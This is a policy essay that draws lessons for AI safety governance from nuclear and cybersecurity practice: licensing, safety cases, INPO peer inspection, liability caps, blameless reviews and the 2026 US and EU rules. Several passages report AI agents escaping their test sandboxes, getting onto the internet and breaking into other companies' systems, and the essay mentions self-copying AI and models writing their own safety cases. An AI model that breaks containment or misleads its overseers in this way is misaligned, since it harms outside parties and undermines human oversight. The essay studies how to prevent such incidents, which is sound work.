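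Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions. An agent that controlled almost every consumer device could cause a disastrous loss of data, and they treat an AI that escapes and copies itself as a case of misalignment. Their main defence against such cases is resilience, or making society better able to absorb failures, partly by preventing power from concentrating in a few places. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to restrict research on superintelligence. These plans can conflict, since spreading powerful AI makes it harder to stop everyone from building something stronger.

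### One history, opposite lessons

AI policy scholars also draw conflicting lessons from the same nuclear events. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to advise on AI, most of them about weapons, strategy or treaties.

| What happened | One lesson for AI | A contrary lesson |
|---|---|---|
| In 1946 the United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear work in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it | Governments can seriously consider radical ideas, so people should propose them again | Rivals reject plans that lock in one country's lead |
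| The IAEA inspects nuclear sites | AI needs a similar agency | Inspectors can't track software as they track uranium, and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules |
| Scientists kept nuclear research secret during the Second World War | Secrecy made physicists more aware of the dangers of their work | Spies got the secrets anyway, and secrecy damages the trust that cooperation needs |
| The threat of retaliation deterred nuclear attack | Countries could deter each other from racing to superintelligence | Rivals can cooperate on safety, as the United States and Russia sometimes did |

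The two entries in a pair do not always contradict each other. A plan can be worth reviving, but on better terms than the Baruch Plan offered. But a writer who picks from only one column can use nuclear history to support almost any policy.

Hatz defends the analogy against critics who say that AI and nuclear technology are too different. Scholars use it to borrow concepts, to learn what won't work and to make ambitious proposals thinkable, and none of these uses requires a close resemblance. For example, it is useful to learn why uranium inspections would not work for software. But her review probably makes the analogy look more fruitful than it is, because she left out works that discussed it without making recommendations for AI.

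Bartha's conditions can help in choosing between the lessons. Hatz reports one interpretation in which the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Some current proposals would have a club of advanced countries restrict other states' access to AI chips. Excluded states could object for the same reason, so the precedent counts against such a club unless its members offer those states something in return. The precedent is much less relevant to an agreement to report accidents, because that would not take technology away from anyone.

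## Nuclear and cybersecurity safety practices applied to AI

Nuclear operators and security engineers adopted accident reporting and several other practices because they expected people to keep making mistakes. AI developers can copy these practices without settling how closely AI resembles a reactor, but each worked under conditions that may not exist in AI.

In the *TIME* article *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023) criticized AI companies for comparing AI's dangers to nuclear ones while rejecting nuclear practice, which treats every small failure as the possible start of a large one. A nuclear plant needs thousands of safety documents, according to DailyAI's account of her views. Khlaaf did not share the companies' fears, and called the risk that language models would soon lead to human-level AI "hypothetical and unproven". But she argued that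 people who believe in a nuclear-sized danger should take precautions to match.

OpenAI's conduct in June 2026 supports her, since staff saw agents doing something unexpected and let the test continue. But a company whose agents carry out millions of tasks a day can't investigate every deleted file as if it were a leaking valve. Reactor operators have the same problem on a smaller scale, so the NRC lists the kinds of event a plant must report, some within hours.

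### Permission before operation

An American power company can't load fuel into a reactor until the NRC has granted a licence. The burden of proof is on the company, which has to analyse the accidents that could happen and show that the plant would withstand them. Licensing does not guarantee safety, since the NRC had licensed Three Mile Island with the control room that confused its crew. But it also gives the regulator a say in how the plant is run later, because the plant may need permission for a test that its safety analysis does not cover. This matters because Chernobyl's reactor exploded during a test, and AI agents broke into other companies during tests in 2026.

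The United States has nothing comparable for AI. Under an order that President Trump signed in June 2026, developers can give security agencies early access to their most capable hacking models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the review is voluntary and that the government can't block a release. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump had cancelled an earlier signing event because he disliked the draft, and that he told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead.

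Licensing AI would also require a standard for judging models. Reactor engineers can calculate how much cooling a core needs, but there is no equivalent calculation for how much misbehaviour in a test makes a model unsafe to release. One way to proceed without such a threshold is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators require safety cases for nuclear sites and extended the practice to offshore oil after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

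Take a hacking test like OpenAI's. The claim that it can't harm outsiders might rest on three others:

- The agent has no route to the internet.
- If it finds one, staff will notice and stop the test before it does any damage.
- Even with time and a connection, the agent won't attack real systems.

In late May an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet when they shouldn't have. That disproved the first claim, so under a safety case the company would have had to stop and write a new argument. A safety case is useful here mainly because it specifies in advance which discoveries should halt the work. It is effective only if those discoveries reach someone with the authority to halt the work, and at OpenAI this discovery did not reach that person.

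### Training, peer inspection and near misses

The operators at Three Mile Island had trained on a simulator that had not been programmed to reproduce the accident they faced. American plants now have simulators that copy their own control rooms, and the NRC licenses operators for a particular plant and requires them to be retested regularly. AI companies could do something similar cheaply by showing on-call staff a realistic version of the alert of 27 June, mixed in with harmless ones, and seeing who stops the test.

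Power companies also began to inspect one another. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 on the advice of the presidential panel that investigated Three Mile Island, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO sends teams, which include staff from other plants, to watch how a plant works. It also collects data on everything from single components to the number of events at a station, so managers can compare their plant with the rest of the industry. If inspectors find a large enough gap, they write it up as an "area for improvement", as an INPO executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

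Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, and the country has not had a nuclear accident since INPO was founded in 1979, according to a news report that the Society of Environmental Journalists excerpted. This record is only weak evidence that INPO prevents accidents. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since then. At the worldwide rate of one meltdown in 3,700 reactor-years, the chance of having none in that time would be about 30 percent even if INPO had achieved nothing. The steep fall in significant events between 1985 and 1999 is better evidence, though regulators and better equipment also contributed.

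INPO has also missed serious damage. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a plant that in 1977 had narrowly avoided an accident like Three Mile Island's, found that acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Less than half an inch of stainless-steel lining was holding back the pressure. INPO and the NRC had both inspected the plant for years without finding the damage.

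Peer inspection worked well partly because it was hard for plants to ignore. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes INPO as an unusually effective case of self-regulation and notes that its inspections affect what plants pay for insurance. Jack Devanney, a blogger who has little respect for government inspectors, says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The power of the regulator, the NRC, mattered too. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the president and chief executive left.

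AI companies share one of the motives that kept utilities cooperating through INPO, because a serious accident at one company could ruin the reputation of all. Trout calls such an accident an "AI Three Mile Island". But most American utilities had a local monopoly when they founded INPO, so they lost nothing by showing their neighbours how they trained operators. AI companies compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival would learn valuable secrets. A permanent staff of inspectors who can't join a competitor for some years after leaving would reduce the problem.

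Voluntary membership is also fragile. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, a presidential commission considered a version of INPO for offshore oil. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted such a body in addition to strong federal regulation. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, a University of Oxford paper that draws on nuclear power and aviation, gives a more hopeful view of what AI companies' own associations can contribute.

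Sharing near misses is the easiest of these practices to transfer. Before Three Mile Island, useful warnings got lost among the many reports that power companies sent the regulator. INPO's analysts now pick out the important reports and tell every plant what to change, and its inspectors check whether each plant has made the changes. AI developers could have benefited from similar sharing in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic began to look for its own break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed one. If OpenAI had told other developers in May that its agents were getting online, those developers could have checked their own tests before the attack on Hugging Face.

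### Who pays for an accident

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor owners must carry insurance for the harm an accident does to others. Each site now has about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The industry isn't liable for damage above that. The operator's insurance covers the damage even if a supplier caused it, so victims don't have to work out whom to sue. Devanney thinks this arrangement led to INPO, because after Three Mile Island the owners realised they were insuring one another.

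The American limit is low compared with the cost of the worst accidents. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, or 12 times the limit.

*Catastrophic Liability* argues that American courts could already hold AI developers responsible for poor safety practices, even where no rule requires better ones. It cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court still found the owner negligent because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. The US standards agency's voluntary guidance on AI suggests having a plan to halt development of a system that proves too dangerous. A developer without such a plan might therefore be liable for the resulting harm, even if its competitors have no plan either.

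The paper adds two ideas from nuclear law. The first is that an AI company should be liable for harm done with a model stolen because of poor security, just as a reactor operator remains liable for harm that outsiders cause because of poor security. The second is that a federal body should certify developers that document their risks and decisions properly, and that certified developers should have their liability capped.

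Certification is essential to this bargain, because a liability cap by itself weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that costs $200 billion, and a safeguard would halve that chance for $100 million a year. The safeguard would save the public an expected $1 billion a year. But if the developer's liability stops at $16 billion, the safeguard would save the company an expected $80 million a year, which is less than it costs. A company that would go bankrupt at $16 billion has the same weak incentive even without a cap. Somebody therefore has to require the safeguard, as Varian's analysis of weakest-link groups also implied.

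Trout would leave more of that work to insurers. He has argued that only developers should be liable for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, regardless of fault and up to a limit. Here he recommends compulsory insurance for such accidents, ideally from a specialised company that the major developers own together, so that each has a reason to inspect the others. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund his research. He acknowledges that insurers sometimes set prices too low to win customers, or settle for superficial checks. They also have no past AI catastrophes on which to base a price. He replies that experienced insurers charge more when a risk is uncertain, which would at least make recklessness expensive.

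### Disclosure, blameless reviews and attack tests

Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately, give it time to write a patch, and then publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. The average time makers took to fix the flaws it reported fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. Deadlines may not be the only reason, but makers now know that the public will hear about a flaw even if they ignore the report.

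This works for the ordinary software around an AI model, such as the service that OpenAI's agents broke through, but less well for the model itself. According to *Catastrophic Liability*, a model that has unexpectedly learned to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons can't be patched without full retraining. That is slightly too pessimistic for a model that runs on its developer's own computers, because the developer can add a filter within hours. The claim holds for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. A trick that works on one company's model often works on other companies' models too, so a researcher who finds one should warn all of them.

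After an outage or a breach, many software companies hold a blameless review. Staff write down what happened and what each person knew at the time, then agree on fixes without punishing anyone for an honest error. The evidence that this works is mostly indirect. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, expected hospital units with better teamwork to make fewer drug errors. She found that they reported more, apparently because their nurses were less afraid to speak up. A rise in reported AI incidents could likewise be a good sign if it means staff are more willing to report them.

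Blameless reviews conflict with liability, because an engineer who expects a lawsuit has a reason not to write down what went wrong. American aviation law addresses this by barring accident investigators' reports as evidence in lawsuits over damages, while victims can still sue on other evidence. A similar rule would suit AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have published unusually frank accounts of the 2026 incidents and may be less frank next time if those accounts lead to fines.

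Companies also pay outsiders to attack their systems. Nuclear regulators use similar tests, and the NRC stages mock assaults on American power plants about every three years. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the US government signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. For outside testing to be useful, the company has to fix the cause of what the testers find, unlike the client that had the same web flaw every year. AI testers also need containment as good as the developer's own. Anthropic's and Meta's agents both reached the internet during exercises run by an outside testing company, so the safeguard became a source of danger, as Perrow warned.

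### The rules in December 2026

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees them all. The controls should keep models from hacking other systems in unintended ways. The accord creates no legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves.

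The accord originally had no dates. In early December the six companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
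| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have the board committee meet and check compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will also start a month before the standards are due, and each company will write its own standards. An auditor can therefore check whether a company follows its rules, but not whether the rules are good. Companies also pay their financial auditors, who had a similar weakness. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public board to inspect financial auditors.

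*Beyond Training* (2026) rates self-regulation without independent certifiers as the weakest of four ways of governing AI, because several technical checks depend on a trusted outsider to confirm the results. Independent auditors or accredited laboratories could improve the rating, according to the paper, so the accord's third layer is worth having if the auditors are free to publish unfavorable findings. The government may also add pressure. Its AI task force told companies in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

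Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has had the legal power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, get access to the models for evaluation and require corrections, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission can also restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. The Next Web notes that developers can also be fined for refusing a request for information.

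OpenAI and Anthropic are the first test of these powers. Both companies volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

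The AI Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the exemption applies, Europe can inspect models on the market but not the experiments that first reveal a new model's capabilities. The AI Office is also small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. By comparison, the NRC had roughly 2,800 employees in 2024 and oversaw fewer than 100 power reactors.

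### The cost of nuclear caution

Nuclear regulation may be a bad model for AI because it made a safe technology expensive. Our World in Data, a research site, estimates that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including those from Chernobyl and Fukushima, while coal causes about 25, mostly through air pollution. Reactors produce about 2,700 terawatt-hours a year. At these rates, that electricity causes around 80 deaths a year, and producing it from coal would cause over 65,000. Rules that lead a country to burn coal instead of using nuclear power can therefore cause far more deaths than they prevent.

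Nuclear projects often take ten to twenty years, according to AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than $30 billion instead of the planned $14 billion and opened about seven years late. An AI model is obsolete within about a year, so a review that took as long as a nuclear project would amount to a ban. It would also delay any good the model could do, for example in medicine.

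One reply is that the low death rate is partly a result of the rules. The AI Now Institute quotes Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist who supports nuclear energy, telling an interviewer that "it's safe because we make it safe", through licensing and learning from what goes wrong. Regulation is also only one cause of the high costs. At Vogtle, construction began before the detailed design was complete, and the reactor's supplier went bankrupt during the project. South Korea regulated its reactors and still built them at falling cost for decades.

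Neither point shows that every American rule was justified, and some probably were not. But the objection applies mainly to slow licensing. Reporting near misses, training staff with realistic alerts and letting inspectors watch a test would delay a model by days or weeks. The comparison with coal also assumes a limit on how bad a nuclear accident can be, which the record supports. If the worst possible AI accident is much larger than any so far, we can learn little about it from a low death rate to date.

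### Paperwork and repeated breaches

Organizations can also produce safety documents without doing the work needed to make a system safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, the document meant to show that it was safe to fly, had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The engineers had left about 40 percent of the hazards unresolved, and almost everyone involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for over 30 years must be safe. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research that found a similar problem in Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima, with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts behind formal compliance.

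Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, and have them written with the people who operate and maintain the aircraft. Reviewers can also look for evidence against the main claim instead of checking that every section is complete. This kind of review is more necessary now that AI can produce convincing documents with almost no effort. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), which Guerra wrote with Khlaaf, criticises plans to have language models draft licensing documents for nuclear plants. An AI company that lets a model write its own safety case would have to trust the model's honesty, which the safety case is supposed to establish.

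Security practice has the opposite fault, because companies get used to being hacked. In 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. A government review board concluded that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Before the board published its report, Russian hackers got into the email of Microsoft's own executives through an old test account that had no second sign-in step.

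Defenders of security practice can argue that most breaches are recoverable, so spending as much to prevent each one as to prevent a meltdown would be wasteful. That is reasonable for a chatbot that leaks a customer's address, but the nuclear rule of proving safety first fits better for a stolen model that can help build a biological weapon or an agent that controls a power grid. The review board's criticism led Microsoft to tie part of its top executives' pay to security. But in January 2025 the incoming Trump administration dismissed the board's members, who were then investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies.
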